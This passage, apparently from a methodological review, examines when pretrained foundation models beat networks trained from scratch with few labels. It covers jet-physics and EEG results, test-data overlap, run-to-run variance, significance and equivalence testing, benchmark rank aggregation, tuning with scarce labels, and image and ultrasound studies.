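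The table shows results for the smallest network, which has about 100,000 parameters. The score is again the *background rejection*, the number of unwanted jets rejected for each one let through, but here the network keeps 30% of the top-quark jets.

| Pretraining jets | Naming jets, 10,000 labels | Naming jets, 1.2 million labels | Filling in particles, 10,000 labels | Filling in particles, 1.2 million labels |
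|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 1,528 | 75 | 1,528 |
| 100,000 | 602 | 1,457 | 287 | 1,335 |
| 1 million | 653 | 1,894 | 406 | 1,350 |
| 10 million | 796 | 2,396 | 487 | 1,644 |
| 100 million | 331 | 2,731 | 539 | 1,793 |

With 10,000 labels, most of the benefit came from the first 100,000 pretraining jets, which raised the rejection from 75 to 602 for the network pretrained to classify jets. With 1.2 million labels, pretraining on the same 100,000 jets gave slightly worse results than starting from random weights, and a clear gain required millions of jets. So a small pretraining set can be very useful when labels are scarce, but a large one is needed when there are many.

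Averaged over the seven combinations of pretraining tasks, each tenfold increase in pretraining data raised the rejection by 182.5 with 1.2 million labels and by 1.4 with 10,000 labels. The effect at 10,000 labels depended on the pretraining task. As pretraining data increased, rejection rose steadily from 287 to 539 for networks that learned only to fill in missing particles. For networks that learned to classify jets, it rose up to 10 million pretraining jets and then fell to 331.

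The fall probably happened because the network specialised too much in the ten kinds of jet it was learning to classify. Something similar happened in the largest network, with 51 million parameters, as its pretraining went on. Elsharkawy and colleagues fine-tuned copies saved at different stages, and the rejection reached 3,106 well before the end of pretraining but was 2,524 for the final copy. They fine-tuned each copy only once, so the exact peak is uncertain.

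The comparison has some weaknesses when labels are few. The researchers varied the pretraining data only for the smallest network, and they warn that larger ones may behave differently. They chose the learning rate for each network size but not for each number of labels. They also used 400,000 labelled validation jets to decide when to stop training, even when the training set had only 1,000. This is natural in particle physics, where simulated labels are easy to produce, but it makes the low-label results hard to apply in a clinic.

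### Why the gain grows in one study and shrinks in another

As the number of labels increased, the gain from pretraining grew in EEG-Arena but shrank in the studies of breathing patterns and of cracks in materials. Several explanations are possible, and some have more evidence than others.

The choice of measure can decide the direction of the trend, as it does in the jet study. The table compares the largest network trained from scratch with the same network pretrained to fill in particles. The *test loss* measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answers, so lower is better.

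| Labels | Rejection, from scratch | Rejection, pretrained | Test loss, from scratch | Test loss, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74 | 12 | 0.5757 | 0.5507 |
| 10,000 | 219 | 24 | 0.5604 | 0.5434 |
| 100,000 | 807 | 1,659 | 0.5469 | 0.5405 |
| 1.2 million | 1,589 | 2,399 | 0.5415 | 0.5406 |

For the same networks, pretraining worsened rejection with few labels and improved it with many. It improved the loss most with 1,000 labels, and that benefit had almost vanished by 1.2 million. Rejection depends on the few ordinary jets that look most like top-quark jets, whereas the loss averages over all the jets. EEG-Arena's two measures count right and wrong answers, so they could miss an improvement in the predicted probabilities. It is an open question whether EEG-Arena's trend would change under the loss or AUROC.

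Full fine-tuning may need a fair number of labels before pretraining helps. The jet results also support this, at least for rejection. With 10,000 labels, pretraining to fill in particles raised the smallest network's rejection from 75 to 539 and the middle-sized one's from 369 to 484, but lowered the largest one's from 219 to 24. With 100,000 labels, pretraining roughly doubled the rejection of both larger networks. Larger networks seemed to need more labels. Chen and colleagues explain the EEG-Arena results in much the same way, saying that pretrained representations need enough labels to align them with the task.

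For brain waves, though, this is still a conjecture. Chen and colleagues also ran linear probes in the same experiments, so someone could test it by recalculating the gain with the better method at each budget.

Another possibility is that neither network had learned much at 2% of the labels. If both score 51% on a two-class task, the measured gain is zero however good the pretrained weights are. Some EEG-Arena tasks may be hard enough for this to happen. The indirect evidence is that baselines in the left-or-right listening task scored near 50% for new listeners even with all the labels. The average scores of both versions at each budget would show whether this happened, since a gain of 0.4 points means something different at 51%, which is near chance, than at 75%. Poor performance from scratch doesn't always mean a small gain, though. With only 1,000 labels, the largest jet network had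 a rejection of 74 from scratch and 662 after pretraining to classify jets.

A mismatch between pretraining and the target task would also make the gain depend on labels, because fine-tuning would have to rebuild more of the network. Elsharkawy and colleagues found clear evidence that the pretraining task matters, since networks pretrained only to generate jets recognised them about as well as networks trained from scratch, or worse. Their evidence that mismatched data matter is weaker. Pretraining to classify jets helped greatly when labels were few, and the pretraining and target jets came from the same simulation programs. EEG datasets, by contrast, vary in their electrodes, equipment and purpose. This difference fits the mismatch explanation, but jet physics and EEG differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

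EEG-Arena's average at 2% also mixes tasks with very few labels and tasks with thousands, which may make it harder to interpret. And if the number of passes through the data was fixed, both networks may have received too few weight updates to learn much at the smallest label budgets. This last explanation is pure conjecture, but it would be easy to test.

The two EEG studies conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues varied the number of labels within each task, while Wang and colleagues compared small datasets with large ones that also differed in task and number of electrodes. Wang and colleagues' finding that pretraining always helped on their smallest dataset comes from one task with about 2,000 labels, which could fall anywhere in EEG-Arena's range of label budgets.

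### When the test data were in the pretraining set

*Data overlap* means that some of the target task's data, especially test data, were in the pretraining set. Suppose that 20 of the clinic's 50 test recordings were in a public archive that a foundation model was trained on. If the model is right on 19 of those 20 and on 24 of the other 30 (80%), it scores 86% overall. Its accuracy for new patients would be closer to 80%, so a small network that scores 84% would be the better choice despite its lower test score.

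When test recordings also appear in the pretraining data, the bias depends on the kind of pretraining. If the pretraining used diagnostic labels, the model may have learned the labels of some test recordings. Self-supervised pretraining doesn't use labels, so the advantage is subtler. The network has adjusted its features to the noise and patient characteristics in those particular recordings, which it couldn't do for a new patient.

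Neuro-GPT's developers pretrained it on the Temple University Hospital corpus, a large EEG archive that is also the source of two of its test datasets, TUAB and TUEV. Wang and colleagues describe these as in-domain tasks for the model but don't report whether the pretraining included their test recordings. After tuning, Neuro-GPT scored 0.778 on TUAB, below the 0.800 of a supervised network with default settings, but any overlap could still have raised its score. The safe course is to leave a result out of the rankings whenever a model's pretraining data directly overlaps with the test dataset, as Chen and colleagues did in EEG-Arena.

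Datasets with different names can contain the same recordings. Six of EEG-Arena's 23 datasets (TUAB, TUAR, TUEP, TUEV, TUSL and TUSZ) are parts of the Temple University Hospital (TUH) corpus, so a model pretrained on "the TUH corpus" may have seen recordings from any of them. Researchers should trace each dataset back to its original source, then compare patient and recording IDs where these exist. Where they don't, it helps to search for near-copies. Identical files are easy to find, but developers often filter, resample and split recordings, so the search has to convert both sets to a common format and look for segments that match almost exactly. The same patient may also appear in both sets with different recordings, which only patient IDs will reveal.

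Researchers can prevent overlap more easily when they do the pretraining themselves. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey*, had 310,583 galaxy images from one sky survey. They set aside 5,000 to label by eye and pretrained on the other 305,583. Because an image of one galaxy can include its neighbour, they labelled only galaxies at least 12 arcseconds from any other galaxy in the set, twice the distance by which their training procedure randomly shifted the images. They applied the same rule between labelled training and test galaxies. A pretraining galaxy can still appear at the edge of a test image, but it is never the galaxy to be classified.

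When developers don't publish the pretraining set, outsiders can't check it for overlap with the test data. The best remedy is to test on data the model can't have seen. Recordings made after the model's release are safe if they come from new patients, and unpublished recordings are safe unless the hospital has shared its archive with the developers. The clinic's 300 recordings probably qualify, which makes its own small test more trustworthy than a published benchmark score as far as overlap is concerned.

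If only older public data are available, researchers can ask the model's developers whether specific datasets were in the pretraining set, and report the answer or the lack of one. Researchers can also compare the model's lead over a supervised baseline on the public data with its lead on a small private set. If the lead disappears on the private set, the public data may have been in the pretraining set, though a difference in patient population could have the same effect. Without these checks, a lead on public data gives at most an optimistic estimate of how well the model might do on new patients.

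## Telling a real difference from noise when data are scarce

Suppose the clinic has given both models the same labels, tuned them properly and ruled out data overlap. Its fine-tuned foundation model correctly classifies 42 of the 50 test recordings, and S4 correctly classifies 40. If the clinic reshuffled its 300 recordings and repeated the comparison, S4 might well score higher, because scores depend on several things that change between repeats.

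| Source of variation | What changes | How to average over it |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The cases a model learns from | Draw several training sets of the same size and train both models on each |
| Random start | Starting weights, order of the examples, dropout | Use a new random seed for every draw |
| Tuning | The settings that the search picks | Repeat the whole search for every draw |
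| Test set | The cases that produce the score | Label more test cases, or test on many different splits |
| Choice of datasets | The tasks in the benchmark | Add tasks, and check how the result changes with a different mix of them |

Many papers average only over random starting weights, which are not the largest source of noise in results. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source of noise at a time on five deep-learning tasks, 200 times each, with the others fixed. Redrawing the data caused the most variation, mainly because a limited test set measures accuracy imprecisely. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and repeating the tuning search caused about as much as changing the starting weights. The total noise was about as large as the improvements that papers on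 these tasks typically reported.

If the clinic trains S4 with ten seeds and scores all ten on the same 50 recordings, the average still reflects whatever is unusual about those 50. Bouthillier and colleagues found that averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights was, at best, as precise as averaging two fully independent repeats. Varying everything except the tuning was much more precise on some tasks, matching up to 100 independent repeats. It took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for repeating the tuning every time, so it is a sensible compromise for anyone who can run only one tuning search.

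### Drawing the data repeatedly

At each training-set size, the clinic should train both models on the same draw, record the gap between them, and repeat with new draws. Each draw can be a nested sequence of subsets, one for each size. Suppose the foundation model leads by an average of 4 points over ten draws of 25 recordings, and the gap has a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that average, is 6/√10 = 1.9 points. A 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.3 to 8.3 points, so even ten draws are not enough to be confident which model is better.

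Repeated draws from a dataset overlap more as they approach its full size, so they show less of how results vary between training sets. Two random draws of 25 from the clinic's 200 training recordings share about 3 recordings, while two draws of 150 share about 112. The results at 150 will therefore look more stable than they would if another clinic collected its own recordings.

The clinic can also redraw the test set, by splitting all 300 recordings into training and test parts many times and averaging the scores. The test parts overlap, so their scores are correlated. If one split's score has a standard deviation σ and the correlation between splits is ρ, the average over K splits has

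variance = σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

A common rule of thumb sets ρ to the share of the data used for testing. With a share of 20% and σ = 4 points, the standard deviation of the mean across splits falls to 2.4 points with 5 splits and 2.0 with 20, and can't fall below 1.8. By this rule, running more than about five splits would hardly be worthwhile.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that the rule is too pessimistic. On real images and text, a single test set would have to be up to about 11 times larger than each split's test set to match the precision of 20 repeated splits. The benefit was smaller with 5 to 100 labels, but it was still growing at 20 splits for every algorithm they tried. If it were fourfold for the clinic, repeated splits with 60 test recordings each would measure accuracy about as precisely as a single test set of 240, without any extra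 labelling. Few researchers use repeated splits. Eve and colleagues cite a survey of 10,963 machine-learning studies in healthcare, of which fewer than 14% reported any cross-validation.

Repeated splits can also change which model looks better. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative, on 3,000 restaurant and shop reviews. XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT on 70–85% of single splits, but its average was slightly lower because it occasionally failed to learn at all. XLM-RoBERTa is probably the better choice for someone who can spot a failed run on validation data and train again, but otherwise BERT is safer.

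### How many test items a comparison needs

Suppose one model is right on 80% of 200 test items and another on 83%. An accuracy p measured on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.8 points for the first model and 2.7 for the second. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 2.7²) = 3.9 points. The 3-point gap is smaller than its standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about −5 to 11 points.

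To detect a true gap of this size, researchers usually aim for a test that finds it 80% of the time (80% *power*) and wrongly reports a gap 5% of the time when there is none. The number of items needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·(0.80·0.20 + 0.83·0.17) / 0.03² ≈ 2,600

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors an observed gap must reach to be significant at the 5% level. The true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of experiments to reach that threshold.

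Scoring both models on the same items reduces the number, because only the items on which exactly one model is right show which is better. If the models disagree on a share d of the items and the true gap is g, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·(d − g²) / g²

With d = 0.10 and g = 0.03, this gives about 860 items. If the two models' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 30% of items at these accuracies, which again gives 2,600 items.

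| True gap | Models disagree on 10% of items | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |

The clinic's 50 test recordings are far too few for any of these. Even with repeated splits, the clinic can at best detect large gaps between models.

### Paired tests and bootstrap intervals

A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. In the example with 200 items, a 3-point gap with 10% disagreement means that the models differ on 20 items, with one model right on 13 and the other on 7. Twenty fair coin flips split at least that unevenly 26% of the time, so p = 0.26. This is McNemar's test, the standard paired test for two classifiers. If the clinic's two models disagreed on only 5 of the 50 recordings and the foundation model was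 right on all 5, it would lead by 10 points, but p would still be 0.0625.

A significance test must count independent cases. Álvarez Casado and colleagues had thousands of overlapping ten-second windows of breathing signals, but their test data came from only ten people, so they averaged the results over seeds and windows for each person and compared ten pairs. They used a sign-flip test, which tries every way of reversing the signs of the ten differences and counts how often the total is at least as extreme as the one observed. In their first set-up, pretraining helped all ten people, so only 2 of the 1,024 sign patterns are that extreme, giving p = 0.002.

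A *bootstrap* gives an interval instead of a p-value. A program draws 200 items with replacement from the 200 test items, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the gap between the two models and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works for AUROC as well as accuracy. If some patients have several recordings, the program should draw patients rather than individual recordings. Al-Masud and colleagues drew 1,000 such samples for every pair of ECG models and treated a pair as tied if the interval for the difference included zero. But they resampled only the test set, so their intervals leave out the variation between training runs.

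Confidence intervals that ignore run-to-run variation can be much too narrow. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated two training methods whose AUROC varied by 0.01 from run to run. When they resampled only test items, their 95% intervals contained the true difference about 53% of the time, and adding runs didn't help. Resampling the runs as well raised the figure to 84% with two runs per method and about 95% with five to eight. An interval based on test items alone describes two particular trained networks, which is enough if a clinic will deploy one of them but not for a claim about pretraining in general.

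Bouthillier and colleagues recommend a criterion that accounts for run-to-run variation. They train both methods on many paired splits and count the share on which one wins. They call that method better if the share is reliably above one half and could plausibly exceed three quarters. In simulations with 50 splits, this criterion missed about 30% of real improvements and gave about 5% false positives, while comparing one run of each method missed about 75% and gave about 10% false positives. But the criterion ignores the size of each win, so it would tend to favour XLM-RoBERTa in the review example despite its lower average. Splits of one small dataset also share most of their cases. Eve and colleagues found that significance tests within a single cross-validation detected real differences much less often than average scores ranked the models correctly, and that adding splits didn't improve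 this.

### Many comparisons, and claims of no difference

A benchmark that tests 30 foundation models against one baseline at the 5% level has up to a 79% chance of at least one false win even if none is better. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here giving 0.0017. With ten test participants the sign-flip test can't produce a p-value below 0.002, so no model could pass.

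Holm's method is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and controls the risk of false positives just as well. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. In their first set-up, Álvarez Casado and colleagues compared their pretraining task with training from scratch and with two variants that paired the sensors differently. Correction raised the p-value against training from scratch from 0.002 to 0.006, and the corrected p-values against the variants were 0.20 and 0.54. With 10% of the labels, their task led one variant by about 3.4 points on the validation participants but by 0.55 points on the test participants. A lead typically shrinks like this when the choice was made on validation data.

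Researchers often read a high p-value as proof that two models are equally good, and phrases such as "on par with" are common in comparisons of small models with foundation models. A high p-value may only mean that the experiment was too small. To support a claim of equality, researchers must state in advance how small a difference would not matter, then show that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside that margin. (A 90% interval corresponds to a 5% error rate here, because the test checks each side separately.)

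Knopov and Shvai apply this to an earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model. The AUROCs differed by less than 0.006, and the margin was 0.01, but there were only two runs of each. With the run-to-run variation in that study, two runs each would establish equivalence only about 3% of the time. For 80% power, the number of runs per method is roughly

2·s²·(1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

where s is the standard deviation between runs. With s = 0.008 this gives 11, and a correction for small numbers makes it 12. Four runs give a poor estimate of s, however, and the 95% range for the required number goes from 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai therefore suggest a pilot study and a cautious, high estimate of s.

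### Combining results from many tasks

A broad claim for or against pretraining needs evidence from many tasks. The usual test is Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two models by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. With five tasks, its smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so even a model that wins all five isn't significantly better. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that papers typically use three to five tasks. More tasks don't guarantee a clear answer. Mazrouei (2026) found no significant difference across 14 tabular tasks (p = 0.63) in *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?* Tasks that share patients or recordings, as many in EEG-Arena do, also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

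Raw scores on different tasks may not be comparable, so many benchmarks combine results by ranking the models on each task and averaging the ranks. Researchers then use the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, and the Nemenyi test to find which pairs of models differ.

Average ranks ignore the size of each win, so a model that beats another by 0.1 points on two tasks and loses by 20 on a third gets the better average rank. Average ranks also depend on which other models are included. If model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third, A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Now add two models that finish last on the tasks A won but land between B and A on the task A lost. A's average rank becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B leads, although neither model's scores have changed. This problem is especially likely in benchmarks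 that include several versions of the same model.

*ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark of tabular foundation models, reports both average ranks and standardised scores. For each dataset, it subtracts the average score of all the models from each model's score and divides by the standard deviation. Unlike ranks, standardised scores reflect the size of the wins, but one model that fails badly inflates the standard deviation and makes the differences between the others look small.

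Missing results also distort average ranks when, as in EEG-Arena, each model's average covers only the tasks it can run. For example, two models might always finish in the middle of the field. If one runs on a task with 30 models and a task with 6, it ranks about 15th and 3rd and averages 9. If the other runs only on the task with 6, it averages 3. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by ranking bipolar and ordinary recordings separately, though they warn that comparing BIOT, which is designed for bipolar input, with models built for other inputs may underrate it. Exclusions for data overlap create more gaps, but only in the foundation models' results.

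Averaging scores has the same weakness. If one model scores 90 on an easy task and doesn't run on a hard one, while another scores 92 and 60, their averages are 90 and 76, so the second model looks far worse even though it won the only task they share. According to *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026), the ranking gets worse as the share of missing results and the gap in difficulty between tasks grow. The simplest remedy is to compare two models only on tasks that both support. For a full ranking, the *Bradley–Terry model* gives each model a strength and sets the probability that one beats another to its strength divided by the sum of the two. Fitting the strengths to all head-to-head results gives credit for beating strong opponents. In *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026), rankings by average score quickly became inconsistent as results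 went missing, while the Bradley–Terry rankings stayed much more consistent.

A result can also depend on the mix of tasks. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, checks this by resampling its tasks with the bootstrap and recalculating how often each model beats each of the others. If the interval for a win rate stays above 50%, the result doesn't depend on a few tasks. This check covers only tasks like those in the benchmark. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) notes that a significant lead on the tested datasets doesn't imply a win on a future one.

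A single score can hide how models perform on the tasks a user cares about. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives scores for ten pretrained image models and one trained from scratch, with intervals about a point wide. The from-scratch model came last overall with 42.0, just behind a pretrained generative model with 44.7. On the specialised tasks alone, the from-scratch model scored 63.2 and the generative model 39.0. The narrow intervals are correct for the overall average, but they don't help someone choose a model for a specialised task.

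### Choosing settings with few labels

Tuning also needs labels, and models trained on a few examples are often tuned on a much larger validation set. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) call this *tuned few-shot learning*, as opposed to *true few-shot learning*, where the few given examples are the only labels used for any decision. They argue that anyone with a large validation set could train on it instead.

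"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" measured how much choosing prompts with many held-out examples had inflated language models' few-shot results. For nine models, it used cross-validation on five labelled examples of a factual relation, such as a person's birthplace, to choose among about 12 prompts. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, which earlier work had found using many held-out examples. Cross-validation closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For most model sizes it beat a randomly chosen prompt only about 56% of the time, and using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement.

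Fine-tuning gave a similar result. ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, trains on 32 examples per task. Perez and colleagues tried 16 combinations of two settings on eight language tasks. Choosing the best combination for each task with the full validation set gave an average score of 77.2. Choosing by cross-validation on the 32 examples gave 73.0, slightly below the 73.9 average across all combinations. With that score, ADAPET fell below two older methods it had appeared to beat, although the older methods' published scores hadn't been retested in the same way. Current language models are far stronger and may depend less on the exact prompt, but a handful of labels is still too few to distinguish between settings that differ by a few points.

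A small validation set also makes the best configuration look better than it is. Suppose the clinic tests 40 configurations, all with a true accuracy of 80%, on 50 validation recordings. If their errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 91% by luck alone. Real configurations make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The side that tries more configurations has more chances to score well by luck, so its validation score is more misleading.

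Cross-validation within the training data is the best first remedy. If the clinic also tests on repeated splits, it needs to redo the tuning inside each training part so that no test recording influences a setting. Eve and colleagues treat tuning as part of the method under test for this reason. The results of Perez and colleagues suggest trying very few settings at the smallest training sizes, because cross-validation is more reliable at ruling out a disastrous learning rate than at finding the best one.

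Another remedy is to fix the settings in advance using other datasets. The clinic could tune S4 and the foundation model on samples of 200 recordings from PTB-XL, then apply those settings unchanged to its own data. It would have to do this for both models. It should also check whether the tuning data overlap with the pretraining data. HuBERT-ECG and ECG-FM were pretrained on data that included PTB-XL, so settings that work well for them on PTB-XL may not work well on new patients. Perez and colleagues add that defaults tuned on the benchmark itself don't count as fixed, because they were chosen using its validation labels.

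The label budget should include validation labels, and counting them can change a result considerably. Suppose a pretrained model needs 25 training labels to match a baseline trained on 250, and both use the same 100 validation labels. The label-efficiency ratio is 0.10 if only training labels are counted, but 125/350, or 0.36, with validation labels included. The saving is then a little under threefold instead of tenfold.

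## Results for images and text

Researchers have compared pretraining with training from scratch for longer in image recognition than in any other field. Three studies from 2018 to 2020 found that the advantage of pretraining faded as the number of labels grew, though the training-set size at which it faded differed between studies. Much larger pretrained models have appeared since, and the comparisons have changed as a result.

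### Detecting objects in photographs

By 2018, people who built image software usually started from a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs and fine-tuned it on their own task. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) tested whether the ImageNet stage was necessary. Its main task was object detection on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The network has to draw a box around each object and classify it as one of 80 kinds. The score, *average precision* (AP), runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

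"Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training" (He et al., 2019) compares the same object detector trained from ImageNet weights and from random ones. With all 118,000 training images and a common schedule of 180,000 weight updates, the pretrained detector reached an average precision of 40.3, against 36.8 for the one trained from scratch. With 540,000 updates, the pretrained detector scored 41.1 and the from-scratch detector 41.3. A study that used only the shorter schedule would have reported a 3.5-point gain from pretraining, but that gain disappears with longer training.

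The table shows what happened with fewer images. COCO has about seven labelled objects per image, which gives the estimates in the second column.

| Training images | Labelled objects (approximate) | AP, pretrained | AP, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 830,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 245,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 70,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 24,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

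For the smaller training sets, He and colleagues tuned the settings for the pretrained detector and reused them for the from-scratch one. This favours pretraining, yet the two still tied at 10,000 images. At 1,000 images, tuning the from-scratch detector separately raised its score from 3.5 to 5.4, far below the pretrained detector's 9.9.

On COCO, the advantage of pretraining therefore ended somewhere between 3,500 and 10,000 images. On PASCAL VOC, an older collection, pretraining still led by 82.7 to 77.6 with 15,000 training images. The two results agree if we count labelled objects instead of images. VOC has only 2.3 labelled objects per image, or about 35,000 in all, which falls between the number of COCO objects at which pretraining won and the number at which the two methods tied. This agreement may be partly luck, since VOC also has only 20 kinds of object.

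### Medical images and oversized networks

ImageNet pretraining might be less useful for medical images because an ImageNet photograph usually has one large subject, whereas the signs of eye disease can be a few red dots in a picture of the whole retina. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease, with and without ImageNet pretraining. They tested standard designs such as ResNet-50 and their own smaller convolutional networks, called CBR. The table gives the AUROCs.

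| Network | Parameters (millions) | About 200,000 images, from scratch | About 200,000 images, pretrained | 5,000 images, from scratch | 5,000 images, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.922 | 0.946 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.936 | 0.937 |

With 200,000 images, pretraining hardly mattered, and a network with only 1.1 million parameters reached 0.958 with or without it. With 5,000 images, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score by 0.024 but those of the two smaller networks by at most 0.003. Much of ResNet-50's gain made up for the network being too large for the data. Pretrained ResNet-50 still had the highest score, but it beat the best small network trained from scratch by only 0.010.

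On chest X-rays, pretraining helped all five networks detect edema, a build-up of fluid, but lowered the scores of four of them for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Many of these differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

Raghu and colleagues found that the networks reused ImageNet features mostly in their lowest layers. Random weights with the same scale as the pretrained ones also made training converge much faster, so part of the benefit didn't depend on the features. The dataset that Raghu and colleagues describe as very small has 5,000 images, 25 times as many as the clinic's training set, so the study doesn't cover the range where pretraining should matter most.

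### Rendered images with plentiful labels

Real datasets often have too few labels to show where the learning curves meet. To avoid this problem, Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, rendered images of ten kinds of object, such as chairs and cars, with software that also generated the labels. Each dataset had 240,000 or 480,000 images. They pretrained networks on the images with four self-supervised methods, which don't use labels, then fine-tuned them on labelled subsets of increasing size.

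Here, the *utility* of pretraining is the proportion of extra labels that training from scratch would need to reach the same accuracy. If a pretrained network does as well with 100 labels as a from-scratch network with 500, the utility is 500/100 − 1 = 4, and the label-efficiency ratio is 100/500 = 0.2.

For every method and task, utility was high with few labels and fell towards zero as labels accumulated. The learning curves with and without pretraining usually merged while both were still rising. Newell and Deng conclude that pretraining mainly reduces overfitting. If it also helped a network fit large datasets better, some of its advantage should have remained. The test favoured pretraining, because the unlabelled images came from the same source as the labelled ones.

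As in the retinal study, pretraining helped the larger network more. With few labels, ResNet-50 did worse than the much smaller ResNet-9 when both started from random weights, but better when both were pretrained.

Newell and Deng also found that linear probe accuracy was a poor predictor of fine-tuning results. On the hardest images, a probe reached 74.5% accuracy on features from AMDIM, a method that learns to match altered versions of an image, but only 32.9% on features from a network that had learned to tell whether an image was upright or rotated. After fine-tuning, however, the second network saved more labels than AMDIM. Freezing part of the network helped somewhat with 100 to 250 labels, but full fine-tuning always gave the best accuracy.

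### What has changed since 2020

Image pretraining sets have grown much larger. DINOv2, a family of image networks that Meta released in 2023, was trained without labels on 142 million images, about 110 times as many as ImageNet has. But extra data alone may not overturn the early results. Kaiming He and colleagues noted that pretraining on 3,000 times as many images as ImageNet had raised COCO scores by only about 1.5 points.

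For people with few labels, the bigger change is that frozen features have improved. On Newell and Deng's hardest images, the best probe scored 17 points below a network trained from scratch, even with every label available. Today a simple classifier on frozen features can do well with 100 labels. Many recent studies therefore compare only ways of using pretrained models, with no network trained from scratch, so they don't measure how much pretraining helps.

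### Natural-world photographs with 3 to 100 labels

*Mind the (Data) Gap* (Stevens, Kline and Rayeed, 2025) compared two methods on 164 two-class tasks about plants and animals, such as telling two similar species apart or judging whether an animal is healthy. The first put the labelled photographs in the prompt of a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. The second combined a frozen image network with a support vector machine, a simple classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Cross-validation within the training examples chose the classifier's settings, so this method used no extra labels for validation.

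The table gives accuracy for three groups of tasks. Classes are balanced, so guessing scores 0.50. SigLIP is an image network trained on photographs paired with text.

| Tasks | Method | 3 labels | 10 labels | 30 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | DINOv2, frozen | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Species | Gemini Flash 2.0, prompted | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Health | SigLIP, frozen | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
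| Health | Gemini Flash 2.0, prompted | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Behaviour | SigLIP, frozen | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Behaviour | Gemini Flash 2.0, prompted | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

On the behaviour tasks, prompting was ahead with 3 labels but 16 points behind with 10. The gap then widened in all three groups, partly because Gemini's accuracy fell. Gemini Flash 2.0 dropped to the level of guessing on these tasks, although Stevens and colleagues describe the language models as reaching a plateau after 10 to 30 examples.

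Some of that drop may come from how the researchers used the model rather than from its ability to recognise animals. On tasks about the overall look of a photograph, Gemini scored 0.33 with three examples, well below chance. A model that simply couldn't do the task would score near chance on balanced classes, so Gemini was probably giving answers in the wrong form or confusing the labels. The study also used language models from early 2025 or before, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The rise in the frozen networks' scores is a more reliable result because it doesn't depend on prompts.

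With 30 labels, a standard-size DINOv2 network recognised species and ages better than SigLIP and CLIP, which were both trained on images with text. These two were better at recognising behaviour and context. Among the SigLIP networks, using ten times as many labels consistently raised accuracy more than using ten times as much computation per image.

### Heart ultrasound

Utseth and colleagues found that foundation models had the lead in a study of heart-ultrasound views when labels were limited. This was true even of models pretrained on ordinary photographs, which look very different from ultrasound images, and used with only a linear probe. Models pretrained on medical images closer to the task did better. With enough labels, the task-specific ResNet was competitive on typical cases, but the more general foundation models did better on difficult cases unlike the training data.

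Other ultrasound studies agree only in part. In *CardioBench* (2025), which compared foundation models on eight heart-ultrasound datasets, general-purpose models did well overall but had difficulty telling views apart, the task Utseth and colleagues chose. Both results can be true because a general model may be worse at views than an ultrasound model and still beat a network trained on only a few labelled images.

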